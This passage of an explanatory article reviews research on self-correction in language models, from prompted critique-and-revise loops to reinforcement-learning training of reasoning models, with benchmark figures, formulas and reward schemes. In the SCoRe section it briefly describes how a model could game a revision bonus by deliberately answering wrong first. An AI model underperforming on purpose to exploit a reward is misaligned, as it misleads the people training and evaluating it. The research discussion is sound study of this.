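# How reinforcement learning moves self-critique from external scaffolds into reasoning models

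## What are a reflection scaffold and a reasoning model?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. These models make mistakes when they answer questions, write software and solve mathematical problems. Reflection, in which a model checks, doubts or corrects text it wrote earlier, is a partial remedy. Around 2023, researchers mostly prompted reflection with an external program that asked the model for an answer, then a criticism of that answer, then a better answer. Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models that write such checks unprompted while reasoning. Researchers still dispute how much of the external program's work these models now do, and how well they do it.

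### One call to a model

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A simple routine picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end or the output reaches a length limit. The whole process, from prompt to finished output, is one model call. During a call, the model can add to its text but can't delete any of it.

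A language model works only from its parameters (the numbers set by training) and its context window (the text it can take in at once). *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a language model as a memory-less function. A call doesn't change the parameters, so a second call retains nothing from the first unless the second prompt includes the first output. Chatbots add that output out of the user's sight, which is why they appear to remember a conversation.

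A base model has been trained only to predict the next token across a very large body of text, so it continues whatever text it is given. After an exam question, it may write an answer or the next question.

A model that answers a hard question at once has nowhere to write intermediate results. In a chain of thought, the model writes out each step, and later steps can draw on that text. Van Duijn and colleagues recount that in 2022, Wei and colleagues put worked solutions into the prompt and raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 16% to 47%. Kojima and colleagues then found that adding a single sentence, "Let's think step by step," gave much of the benefit. But a wrong step also stays in the text, and later steps build on it.

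A reasoning model is a model trained to write, without needing a special prompt, a long chain of thought before it answers.

### One problem, worked twice

A school buys 7 boxes of 12 pens and gives 3 pens to each of 26 pupils. How many pens are left? The school bought 84 and gave away 78, so 6 remain.

Suppose a program calls the model three times to solve the problem. The first prompt contains the problem and a request to solve it, and the model writes a draft: 7 × 12 = 84, 26 × 3 = 68, 84 − 68 = 16. The second prompt contains the problem, the draft and a request to look for errors. The model writes that 84 is right, but that 20 × 3 = 60 and 6 × 3 = 18, so 26 × 3 is 78, not 68. The third prompt contains all of this and a request for a corrected solution. The model writes 84 − 78 = 6, and the program returns 6 to the user.

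The program is a scaffold. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) gives the definition that fits best: a scaffold leaves the model fixed, calls it repeatedly, keeps state between calls and chooses later queries based on earlier answers. Many researchers call the same thing a "harness". The pen example is a critique-and-revise loop, which is about the simplest kind of scaffold. The systems Self-Refine and Reflexion made such loops popular in 2023. Tree of thoughts is a more elaborate scaffold, in which a few lines of ordinary code run a search. The code asks the model for several possible next steps, asks it in separate calls to rate them, and backs out of a branch that rates badly.

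A reasoning model can work through the same problem in one call. Its chain of thought might read: "7 × 12 = 84 pens. 26 × 3 = 68, so 84 − 68 = 16 are left. Wait, 20 × 3 is 60 and 6 × 3 is 18, so that should be 78. Then 84 − 78 = 6." The model then gives its final answer. Checking and correcting work within the chain of thought is in-chain reflection, and "wait" is a reflection marker.

The arithmetic is the same in both versions, down to the slip and the repair. What differs is where the decisions come from.

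| Decision | Three-call loop | One chain of thought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When to criticise | The program sets it: once, after every complete draft, right or wrong | The next-token probabilities set it: "wait" can follow any step, or never appear |
| What text the criticism draws on | The program pastes in the problem and the draft, and could leave out the draft's working | Everything so far is in the context, including the slip |
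| What becomes of the draft | The program can keep it or throw it away | It stays in the context |
| When to stop | The program stops after one revision, or when a critique reports no error | The model ends its reasoning by writing the text that closes it, unless it first reaches a token limit |

A programmer can edit a scaffold's code so that it criticises each answer twice instead of once. A reasoning model has no equivalent line of code, because its tendency to check its work at certain points is spread across its parameters. To change when it checks, a developer has to prompt it differently or train it again.

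Van Duijn and colleagues find the term "self-reflection" somewhat anthropomorphic and leave open whether the model or the harness does the reflecting. In the pen loop, the model found the 68 only because the program had told it to search for errors. The single chain does not divide the work this way. Developers still routinely run reasoning models inside harnesses that manage tools, memory and further calls, so a current system may well have reflection in both the model's reasoning and the harness.

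### The stages of training

Training a base model on general text is pretraining. Three further stages can change how often, and where, a model writes something like "wait".

Mid-training comes between pretraining and the final stages. The model still learns to predict text, but from a smaller and more selective body of it. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes the typical mixture as specialised material such as code and mathematics, plus instruction-formatted text, blended with some general pretraining data. *OctoThinker* (2025) notes that mid-training has no agreed definition, and traces the term to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. Because the term is so loose, a developer may release a "base model" whose mid-training already included many worked solutions, some with second thoughts written in. If that model reflects, it may be repeating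 patterns from that training data.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. If the example is a solution to the pen problem, training raises the probability of each token in it, given the tokens before. If the solution contains a mistake followed by "wait", the model learns to write both. It learns from another writer's mistakes what a correction looks like and roughly where one tends to appear.

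Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts. Suppose the model writes eight solutions to the pen problem. An automatic check compares each final number with the correct answer, 6, and rewards those that match. Training then makes the tokens in the rewarded attempts more probable and, in most versions, the tokens in the failed attempts less probable. This is an outcome reward because it depends only on the final number, not on the working. A solution with no errors gets the same reward as one that makes an error and corrects it, or one in which two errors cancel out.

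An outcome reward therefore reinforces reflection only to the extent that attempts containing it reach right answers more often than attempts without it. It also can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces at least occasionally. If none of the eight attempts includes a check, the reward can't reinforce checking. Much of the argument over DeepSeek-R1-Zero stems from this second limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek produced that model by zero-RL, which means applying reinforcement learning to a base model without supervised fine-tuning first.

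### Monitoring and control

Psychologists had terms for checking one's own work long before language models existed. Metacognition is, roughly, thinking about one's own thinking. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) splits it into two levels. The object level does the work itself, such as recalling a date or multiplying two numbers. The meta level keeps a running model of that work, but the object level has no model of the meta level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level up to the meta level. Control is the flow back down, which starts, continues or stops an action.

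When a student answers an exam question and feels unsure, that doubt is monitoring. Rereading the question and deciding whether to cross out the answer are both forms of control.

Hardy, Kostal and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *Beyond the Bubble*. They asked 105 undergraduates eight questions on a geology text, had them rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, and later showed them the same questions and let them change their answers. Each extra point of confidence, relative to a student's own average, cut the odds of a change by about 45%. Students changed 46 of 840 answers: 23 from wrong to right, 15 from one wrong option to another, and 8 from right to wrong. Their doubts were therefore informative, but of the roughly 280 first answers that were wrong (about a third), students changed only 38.

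Nelson and Narens report a starker case from memory research. Experimenters told people to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall it, but the people later recalled only 49% of the items. They monitored their learning poorly, yet still relied on that monitoring to decide when to stop studying. Nelson and Narens see this as a reason to study people's reports about their own minds even when the reports are inaccurate, because a system may still use them to guide its behavior.

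Control by itself returns no information, so monitoring and control are logically separate, and a system can have one without the other. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) describes three possibilities for language models. A model may detect that an answer is doubtful but do nothing about it, apply a blanket rule without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, or act on its monitoring. Cacioli asked 20 models, after each of several hundred answers, whether to keep or withdraw the answer. Five kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. Eight withdrew wrong answers at a rate at least 15 percentage points higher than right ones.

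Both versions of the pen problem can fail in these ways. A scaffold that requires a revision after every draft, regardless of the critique, controls the process by a fixed rule. A chain that contains "wait, let me check 26 × 3" and then continues with the incorrect 68 appears to monitor the work but exercises no control.

Mapping the two levels onto a language-model system is partly a matter of choice. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) assigns solution attempts to the object level, and the model's self-assessments and a learned control rule to the meta level. It presents this as a working translation of the psychology, not a literal model of human memory. If the pen loop is read in a similar way, the second call does the monitoring and the program does the controlling. In the single chain, the same parameters produce both the multiplication and the doubt about it in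 one stream of text, so an observer has to decide from the wording which level a sentence belongs to.

In Nelson and Narens's framework, the learner also judges before starting which items will be hard and how to tackle them. Neither version of the pen problem includes this phase. Oh and Gobet (2025) observe in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* that loops in the style of Self-Refine skip it too, generating at once and checking afterwards. They offer no experiment to show that adding the phase would help, but a reasoning model could in principle include it by starting its chain with an estimate of difficulty.

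Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) note in *Metacognition in LLMs* that researchers often use "metacognition" for any reflection on and revision of a model's output, which fits the psychological concept only loosely. A chain of thought full of "wait" counts as metacognition in this loose sense. To meet the Nelson–Narens standard, the doubts it expresses must also carry information about the state of the work, and what the model writes next must depend on them.

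### Two things called internalization

Researchers say that a model has "internalized" a loop in two quite different situations.

In one, the model writes out the loop in a single chain of thought. The direct way to train a model to do this is to join the transcripts of the separate calls and train it on the result. Gai and colleagues did this with a scaffold that arranges calls in a tree, where the calls at the leaves each propose a solution and the calls higher up combine the proposals below them. They flattened each run into one transcript and fine-tuned the same model to reproduce it in a single output. For the pen problem, such a transcript would contain the 68, the objection and the 78. Reinforcement learning can produce a similar result without transcripts to copy. With either method, the reflection remains readable, and the user pays for its tokens every time.

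The other is consolidation, in which the loop runs while developers prepare the training data and the model learns to give only the end product. For the pen problem, the training text would be the question followed by 84 − 78 = 6, without the mistake or the "wait". The extra computation for reflection happens during training, and the model's answer in use is short.

The two call for different evidence. Counting reflection markers gives evidence about the first but not the second, because the count would fall to zero whether consolidation succeeded or training merely suppressed checking. Only accuracy, preferably measured on problems unlike the training set, can distinguish those two outcomes. A consolidated model gets the pens problem right because the slip has become improbable, but if it slips on some other problem, no written check follows to catch the error.

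## How well did external critique-and-revise loops work?

In 2023, critique-and-revise loops looked like an easy way to improve a language model, because they needed only prompts and no training. They substantially improved some kinds of writing and code. On problems with a single right answer, they mostly failed unless something outside the model, such as test results or an answer key, showed which drafts were wrong.

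### One model drafts, criticises and rewrites

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses a three-call loop like the one in the pen example, with the same model in every role. The feedback prompt includes a few example comments, each of which points to a particular phrase or line and proposes a concrete change. The rewrite prompt includes every earlier draft and comment so that the model can avoid repeating old mistakes. The program then asks for feedback again. It stops when the feedback contains a stop signal, such as a high enough score, or after four rounds.

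Self-Refine tested its critique-and-revise loop on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. When GPT-4 had to write a sentence using up to 30 given concepts, the loop raised its score from 15% to 45%. The share of slow programs it sped up rose from 27% to 36%. Its preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25% to 75%, though GPT-4 was also the judge. In a blind comparison, the researchers themselves preferred the refined reply in 48% of cases and the original in 20%, with no preference in the rest.

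The loop barely improved accuracy on GSM8K. GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%, ChatGPT went from 74.8% to 75.0%, and GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%. The problem was the critic, since ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good for 94% of the questions. About a quarter of its drafts were wrong, so it caught at most about a quarter of its errors, even if every objection was justified. When Madaan and colleagues used the correct answers to send only wrong drafts back for rewriting, GPT-3.5 gained almost 5 points, but GPT-4 still gained less than one.

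They also read 35 failed refinements of code and mathematics. In 33%, the feedback put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it suggested a bad fix. Only 6% failed because the model applied good feedback incorrectly.

### Trying again with notes from the last attempt

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) starts the whole task again instead of editing a draft. An Actor attempts the task, an Evaluator scores the attempt, and a Self-Reflection model reads the attempt and its score, then writes a short note about what went wrong and what to try next. The program adds the note to the Actor's next prompt and, to save space, keeps only the last one to three notes. The loop ends when the Evaluator accepts an attempt or the program runs out of retries.

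The Evaluator was a different thing in each experiment, which matters a lot for reading the results.

In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the simulator reports when a chore is complete. A hand-written rule triggered a reflection if the Actor kept repeating an action and getting the same result, or took more than 30 actions. Over 12 rounds of trials, the system completed 130 of 134 chores (97%), about 22 percentage points more than an agent that restarted without notes.

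For HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the Evaluator compared each answer with the correct one. The Actor received only a pass-or-fail result and could keep trying until it failed three times in a row. GPT-4 with access to Wikipedia improved from 39% to 51% on 100 questions. The notes helped, since agents that retried without them never solved a question they had failed the first time. But the retries depended on having the correct answer, which a user with a new question doesn't have.

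For programming, the model wrote up to six of its own tests and the loop ran them. This setting is fairer because the loop used no hidden answers. Accuracy rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, but fell from 80% to 77% on MBPP, a similar set. Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to the tests. Of the programs that passed the model's own tests, only 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval, compared with 16.3% on MBPP. The loop therefore often stopped with a faulty program on MBPP.

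They then removed one component at a time, using 50 hard Rust programming exercises. GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and the full loop solved 68%. Removing the written reflections lowered the loop's score to 60%, and removing the tests instead lowered it to 52%, worse than not revising at all. Without tests, the loop could not detect when a program was already correct, so it kept making harmful edits.

### Taking away the answer key

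In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the reported improvement remained when the model had to judge its own answers. They prompted it to answer, review its answer, and answer again using the review, for up to two rounds. In one condition, a program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the loop as soon as they matched. In the other, the model got no outside information.

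| Model and test | First answer | Answer key stops the loop | No key, one round | No key, two rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
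| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

Every score rose with the answer key, but none rose without it, and most fell. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on samples of 100 or 200 questions, so some of its score differences amount to only a few questions, but the direction is consistent.

They objected that, in the earlier work, the answer key protected right answers from revision, so the loop could turn a wrong answer into a right one but never the reverse. On a multiple-choice test such as CommonSenseQA, a retry also reveals that the last choice was wrong, so even a random guess among the remaining options would raise the score. The objection applies to Reflexion's HotpotQA result, but not to its programming results.

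GPT-3.5's sharp drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA may be partly due to the prompt, which told the model to "find problems with your answer" whether or not there were any. Huang and colleagues therefore tried three prompts with more neutral wording on GPT-4-Turbo and the open model Llama-2. The wording affected how much accuracy fell, but none of the prompts raised it on either test.

Huang and colleagues also criticized Self-Refine's test of writing text from a list of concepts. The initial prompt did not clearly require the model to use all of them, so the feedback step was partly supplying a missing instruction. Madaan and colleagues had reported that the loop raised ChatGPT's score from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues asked for all the concepts at the start, a single call scored 82%, and adding the loop lowered the score to 75%.

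*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found the same two faults across the wider literature. Some studies used correct answers inside the loop, and others started from drafts that a better prompt would have improved. In some Self-Refine tasks, even the worked examples in the first prompt didn't match the task. Excluding such studies, the paper found no major work in which prompting alone let a model correct itself on general tasks.

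Kamoi and colleagues did find three situations in which correction works. The first is a task with reliable outside feedback, such as writing a program that can be run. The second is a task where checking is much easier than answering. If a model lists politicians born in New York, for example, it can check each name with a separate, simpler question. The third is large-scale training of the model to give or use feedback. They concluded that the bottleneck was producing good feedback, because models could usually improve an answer once they had it. They doubted the assumption behind many of these loops, that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one, except for tasks that are unusually easy to check.

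Neither paper shows that self-criticism is useless for prose. Huang and colleagues explicitly limited their conclusion to reasoning, and thought models might judge the style or safety of a reply better than the logic of a proof.

### When does one round of revision help?

Simple algebra shows why the same loop can help one model and hurt another. Suppose a fraction *p* of drafts is right, the critic wrongly flags a fraction *f* of these, and revision breaks a fraction *b* of the right drafts that were flagged. The loss, as a fraction of all drafts, is therefore *pfb*.

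The remaining drafts, a share 1 − *p*, are wrong. The critic flags a fraction *h* of them, its hit rate, and revision repairs a fraction *r* of those it flags. The gain is (1 − *p*)*hr*. If the program leaves unflagged drafts alone, accuracy after one round is

*p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*hr*

and the round helps only if (1 − *p*)*hr* > *pfb*.

This example uses illustrative values of *h* = 0.5, *r* = 0.4, *f* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.3. The critic has some ability to detect errors, since it flags wrong answers two and a half times as often as right ones. The results below show its effect on 1,000 problems.

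| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right drafts | 600 | 900 |
| Right drafts flagged, then broken | 120, then 36 | 180, then 54 |
| Wrong drafts flagged, then repaired | 200, then 80 | 50, then 20 |
| Right answers after revision | 644 | 866 |

The weaker model's accuracy rises from 60% to 64.4%, while the stronger model's falls from 90% to 86.6%. The critic and the repairs are equally good for both models, but the stronger one starts with more correct answers that revision can break and fewer wrong answers that it can fix.

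With these rates, the break-even point is *hr*/(*hr* + *fb*), or about 77%. If the rates stayed constant, further rounds would move any model's accuracy towards 77%, whether it started above or below. The rates would probably change, because the errors left after one round are those that the critic missed or the revision couldn't fix.

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) had already separated keeping right answers from fixing wrong ones. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, does the same with one combined rate for each, the share of wrong answers corrected (*hr* here) and the share of right answers corrupted (*fb*). A loop breaks even when *hr* is *p*/(1 − *p*) times *fb*, where *p* is the model's starting accuracy. That multiple is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a loop that corrupts more than about 5% of right answers will lose accuracy even if it fixes every error.

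The formula also makes Huang and colleagues' objection precise. An answer key sets *h* to 1 and *f* to 0, so the loss term disappears and the loop can't do harm. Reitich applied this to GPT-4's results on Huang and colleagues' 200 GSM8K problems. GPT-4 began with 191 right answers and reached 195 with the key, so it must have corrected exactly four of its nine errors. Without the key it fell to 183, so it must have changed at least eight right answers to wrong ones, and possibly as many as 17.

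If a program always prompts for a revision, regardless of the critique, *h* and *f* are both effectively 1. The only remaining safeguard is the model's tendency to keep a right answer when told to revise it. Shinn and colleagues' Rust experiment without tests was close to this case.

### What later measurements added

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured these effects in 29 open-weight models on three tests. Accepting every revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. Accuracy fell most often on yes-or-no reading questions (20 of 28 models), compared with 10 of 28 on GSM8K.

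Two of Zhang's cases clearly show the effect of starting accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on the reading questions each repaired 35% of their wrong answers. The 8B model started at 17% accuracy and gained 25.5 points, despite breaking 19% of its right answers. The 70B model broke only 5% of its right answers but lost 1.1 points, because it started at 89% and would have needed to repair about 46% of its errors to break even.

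The 25.5-point gain is somewhat suspect, though, because a starting accuracy of 17% on GSM8K is oddly low for Llama-3.1-8B. The revision may have made up for a poor first prompt or a tight length limit, much as Huang and colleagues found with Self-Refine.

Much of the harm from revision comes from models objecting to work that was correct. *MatSciBench* (2025), a materials science benchmark, tested self-correction in five models that don't write long chains of thought. Revision worsened 342 answers and improved 233. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had flagged an error that didn't exist. Accuracy fell most on the easy questions, as the formula would predict for questions that the models mostly get right.

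Better error detection alone might not be enough. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that on a multiple-choice test, five models revised their wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as their right ones, yet their overall gain was close to zero. Even when the correct answers guided revision, repair rates were as low as 17%, compared with 33% for a random new guess. This complicates Kamoi and colleagues' view that feedback is the bottleneck. At least on this test, the models often seemed to recognize which answers needed revising but then chose another wrong option.

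Stronger models may also make errors that are harder to repair. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. Its explanation, that stronger models make "deeper" errors, is still a hypothesis. If it is right, *r* falls as *p* rises, and prompted loops become less useful because there are fewer errors to correct and a smaller share of them gets corrected.

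Some later results are more positive. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared many correction methods across several models and found that most outperformed a plain prompt. Self-Refine raised scores by an average of 5 points on GSM8K, 7 on harder mathematics and 22 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Reflexion lowered GSM8K scores by 19 points without outside tools and raised them by 3 with tools.

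The comparison has weaknesses. Each test had only about 100 questions, and the plain prompt scored 18.6% on GPQA, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing on its usual four-option questions. Some of that 22-point gain is therefore probably due to the low baseline. On GSM8K, asking for a chain of thought did as well as Self-Refine. Tie and colleagues also report that extra correction loops gave reasoning models little benefit and added a lot of time.

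Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) review the field in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* and reach conclusions similar to Huang and Kamoi's. Their main worry is that self-critique is circular. A critic with the same blind spots as the writer will approve the same mistakes, and self-questioning can't supply a fact that the model never learned. Test results and search engines solve this by providing information from outside the model, although the model may still misjudge why a test failed.

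Prompted self-correction can work, especially when the first answer is poor or something reliable checks it, but it is a bad default for a model that already gets most answers right. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the title of Huang and colleagues' paper.

### Why move the loop into the model?

Cost was one drawback of these loops. Huang and colleagues' procedure takes three model calls for one round of revision and five for two, and later calls have to process the earlier text again. They also compared a debate, in which copies of GPT-3.5 read and responded to one another's answers, with a majority vote over independent answers. With nine answers each on GSM8K, the vote reached 88.2% and the debate 83.0%. A vote needs answers that a program can count, so it can't replace a loop that polishes prose, but on these math problems it made better use of the same number of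 answers. A reasoning model's chain of thought also uses extra tokens, but it can be short when the problem is easy.

The fixed schedule was another weakness, since a loop like Self-Refine has the model criticize every complete draft, good or bad. Zhang tried adding a small classifier that used features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence, to decide whether to revise. For one model on the reading questions, revising everything cut accuracy from 81% to 72%, while revising selectively raised it to 86%. But for another model on a test of causal reasoning, revising everything raised accuracy from 56% to 84%, and the classifier blocked the entire gain. Zhang calls these results exploratory, but they suggest that the choice of when to revise has a large effect on accuracy, and that an external classifier can make that choice badly.

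Finally, prompted loops use a general-purpose model that nobody has trained as a critic. The loop does not reinforce criticism that leads to a right answer or discourage false alarms that ruin a good one. Kamoi and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning could teach models to give useful feedback, but many of the projects they surveyed needed more than 100,000 examples, often written by people or stronger models. Reinforcement learning can do without those examples if a program can check the final answer. By the time Kamoi and colleagues updated their survey, researchers had begun using reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves, and OpenAI had released o1, a reasoning model trained this way.

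## How does training put the loop into one chain of thought?

A critique-and-revise loop produces a transcript that a language model can learn to continue. Developers have trained models to imitate such transcripts, to improve on their own first attempts, to reach correct answers using any reasoning that works, and to judge their own work accurately. Several of the projects below combine two or more of these aims.

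### Flattening a search into a sequence

The clearest argument that one chain can stand in for a scaffold comes from the Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It starts from search scaffolds like tree of thoughts. Let *x* be the problem and *z*₁, *z*₂, … the thoughts written so far. A partial solution *s* consists of the problem and some of these thoughts. A critic *v* reads it and returns feedback *v*(*s*), either as a score or in words. The search algorithm *A* looks at the whole history and chooses which partial solution to work on next:

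*A*(*s*ₜ | *s*₁, *v*(*s*₁), …, *s*ₜ₋₁, *v*(*s*ₜ₋₁))

It then produces feedback on that choice:

*A*(*v*(*s*ₜ) | *s*₁, *v*(*s*₁), …, *s*ₜ)

Both lines take a history and produce its next item. Since tokens can express both thoughts and feedback, the Kimi Team drops the distinction and calls every item *z*. The algorithm becomes *A*(· | *z*₁, *z*₂, …), which extends a sequence, as a language model already does. A developer could therefore train the model to approximate a tree search instead of writing code for one. The number of tokens then serves as the search budget.

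In the pen problem, *s*₁ is the draft that ends in 16, *v*(*s*₁) is the comment that 26 × 3 makes 78, and *s*₂ is the corrected solution. The three written in order form the single chain with "wait" in the middle.

The training objective is short. The model, with parameters θ, writes a chain *z* and then an answer *y*, and training looks for the θ that maximises

E[*r*(*x*, *y*, *y*\*)]

This is the average reward over the training problems, where *r* is 1 if *y* agrees with the correct answer *y*\* and 0 if not. It has no term for criticism, backtracking or revision.

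The argument shows that a chain can hold a search, but not that training will produce a good one. A scaffold's code keeps track of every branch and always calls the critic, while a model has to learn to do both. A scaffold's critic, *v*, can be a separate model trained to judge, but in a single chain the same parameters write each thought and judge it, so Tayal and colleagues' worry about shared blind spots applies here too. The whole search also has to fit in the context window, which is why the Kimi Team put so much work into training with contexts of 128,000 tokens.

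### Imitating searches that go wrong

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues tried flattening on a small scale in *Stream of Search (SoS)* (2024), before OpenAI released o1. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a clean solution for making 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44 is 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80, 98 − 80 = 18. A search for the same target lists five opening moves, follows each one a step further, then returns to 74 − 44 = 30 and finds 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18.

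Gandhi and colleagues ran 12 simple search strategies on Countdown puzzles and saved 500,000 searches as text, including the wrong turns and the moves back to earlier positions. Only about 57% of the searches reached the target. They trained a small model from scratch on these texts and an identical one on 500,000 clean solutions. Despite seeing far fewer correct solutions, the model trained on searches solved 51% of new puzzles, compared with 26% for the other.

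Part of that gap comes from extra tries. The second model gives one line of arithmetic, while the first can explore many and gets credit if a correct path appears anywhere in its output. Countdown also makes checking trivial, because a number either equals the target or doesn't. Gandhi and colleagues chose to leave the evaluation of unfinished branches implicit, so the traces don't include written assessments of which ones look promising. The first model learned to back out of dead ends, which is only part of what a critic does.

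The model could then improve slightly on the search strategies it had learned from. Three rounds of further training on its own successful searches added about 5 points, and reinforcement learning that took account of correctness and length added about 6. The improved models solved roughly 36% of a sample of training puzzles that the original searches had failed on, and about 4% of those that none of the 12 strategies could solve.

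*Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to small present-day models. An exact checker finds the failed branches in a model's own searches, and each failure becomes a training example in which the right continuation is a command to go back to a particular earlier step. Compared with fine-tuning on clean solutions only, this raised the solve rate by 73 percentage points on a maze-like task where dead ends show up late, by 17 to 18 points on 4 × 4 Sudoku, and by 13 points on a block-stacking task. The model learns when to turn back and where to, but it still needs a scaffold to erase the abandoned branch, which a model can't do within one call. When the model writes the command, an outside program deletes that branch from the context and can insert a short note on why the branch failed.

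The Kimi Team trained Kimi k1.5 to imitate examples before starting reinforcement learning. They prompted for long solutions, kept those with verified reasoning, and lightly fine-tuned the model on a small set meant to display four habits: planning steps in advance, evaluating intermediate steps, reflecting on and revising an approach, and exploring alternatives. The model therefore had examples of reflection to copy and didn't have to learn it from the reward alone.

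Imitating corrections can fail to teach a model to fix its own mistakes. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on pairs of wrong and right solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. As training went on, the model got better at correcting the original Gemini's first attempts and worse at correcting its own. Training had changed the errors the model made, so they no longer matched the errors in its data.

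### Rewarding a better second attempt

Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model practises on the mistakes it currently makes. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini answer a problem, then told it that there might be an error and asked it to answer again, correcting any error it found. In one example, the task is to find the remainder when a product is divided by 7. The model first computes 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 and gives the remainder as 1. On the second attempt it replaces 8 with 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7, gets 24, and correctly answers 3. An automatic check scores the attempts during training, but the model never sees the scores, so it has to work out for itself whether anything needs fixing.

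The obvious approach of rewarding a correct second answer failed. Accuracy rose on both attempts, but the gap between them didn't grow, and the model soon learned to leave its answer unchanged in most cases. Kumar and colleagues explain that two strategies score equally well on the training problems. The model can learn to find and fix errors, or it can learn to answer well the first time and then repeat itself. Only learning to fix errors helps when the model's first answer to a new problem is wrong, but the reward doesn't favour that strategy.

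Their method, SCoRe, makes the second strategy less attractive in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and penalises any drift of the first answer away from what the original model would have written. First answers stay about as flawed as before, so the model can raise its reward only by revising well. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

α × (*r*₂ − *r*₁)

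Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the scores for the first and second answers, 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and α is a positive constant, ideally above 1. The reward for the second answer is 1 + α if it corrects a wrong first answer, 1 if both answers are right, −α if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and 0 if both are wrong.

In principle a model could exploit the bonus by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. With α = 2, a repair would earn 3 points over the two attempts, while two right answers would earn only 2. On MATH this can't have happened on any scale, since first-attempt accuracy went up. The results on 500 problems were:

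| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong turned right | Right turned wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitation of wrong-and-right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

In mathematics, a second attempt lowered Gemini's score by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 afterward. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers (*fb* in the formula for when revision helps) and only 1.2 from repairing more wrong ones (*hr*). In programming, by contrast, an older Gemini model's gain from a second attempt on HumanEval rose from 3.0 to 12.2 points mainly because repairs nearly doubled, from 7.9% to 15.2% of problems.

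Both stages contributed. Without the first stage, the gain from revision on MATH was 2.2 points instead of 4.4, and without the bonus it was 2.6. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers produced the most accurate first attempts, at 61.8%, but it did not make the model better at revising, and a prompted revision lowered accuracy by 2.4 points.

Training also made revision worth the compute it uses. With 32 solutions per problem and a majority vote, accuracy rose by 7.4 points when all the solutions were independent attempts, and by 10.5 when half were revisions of the other half. Huang and colleagues had found that voting worked better than debate, but their models had not been trained to correct answers.

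SCoRe moves the decision whether to change an answer into the model, but leaves the loop outside. After the model completes its first answer, a program still asks for exactly one more attempt.

A recent successor trains the same decision under social pressure. In Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, the model answers a science question and then receives a templated message that challenges the answer, asks for a check or approves. The tone says nothing about whether the answer is right. The reward depends on how correctness changes:

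| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

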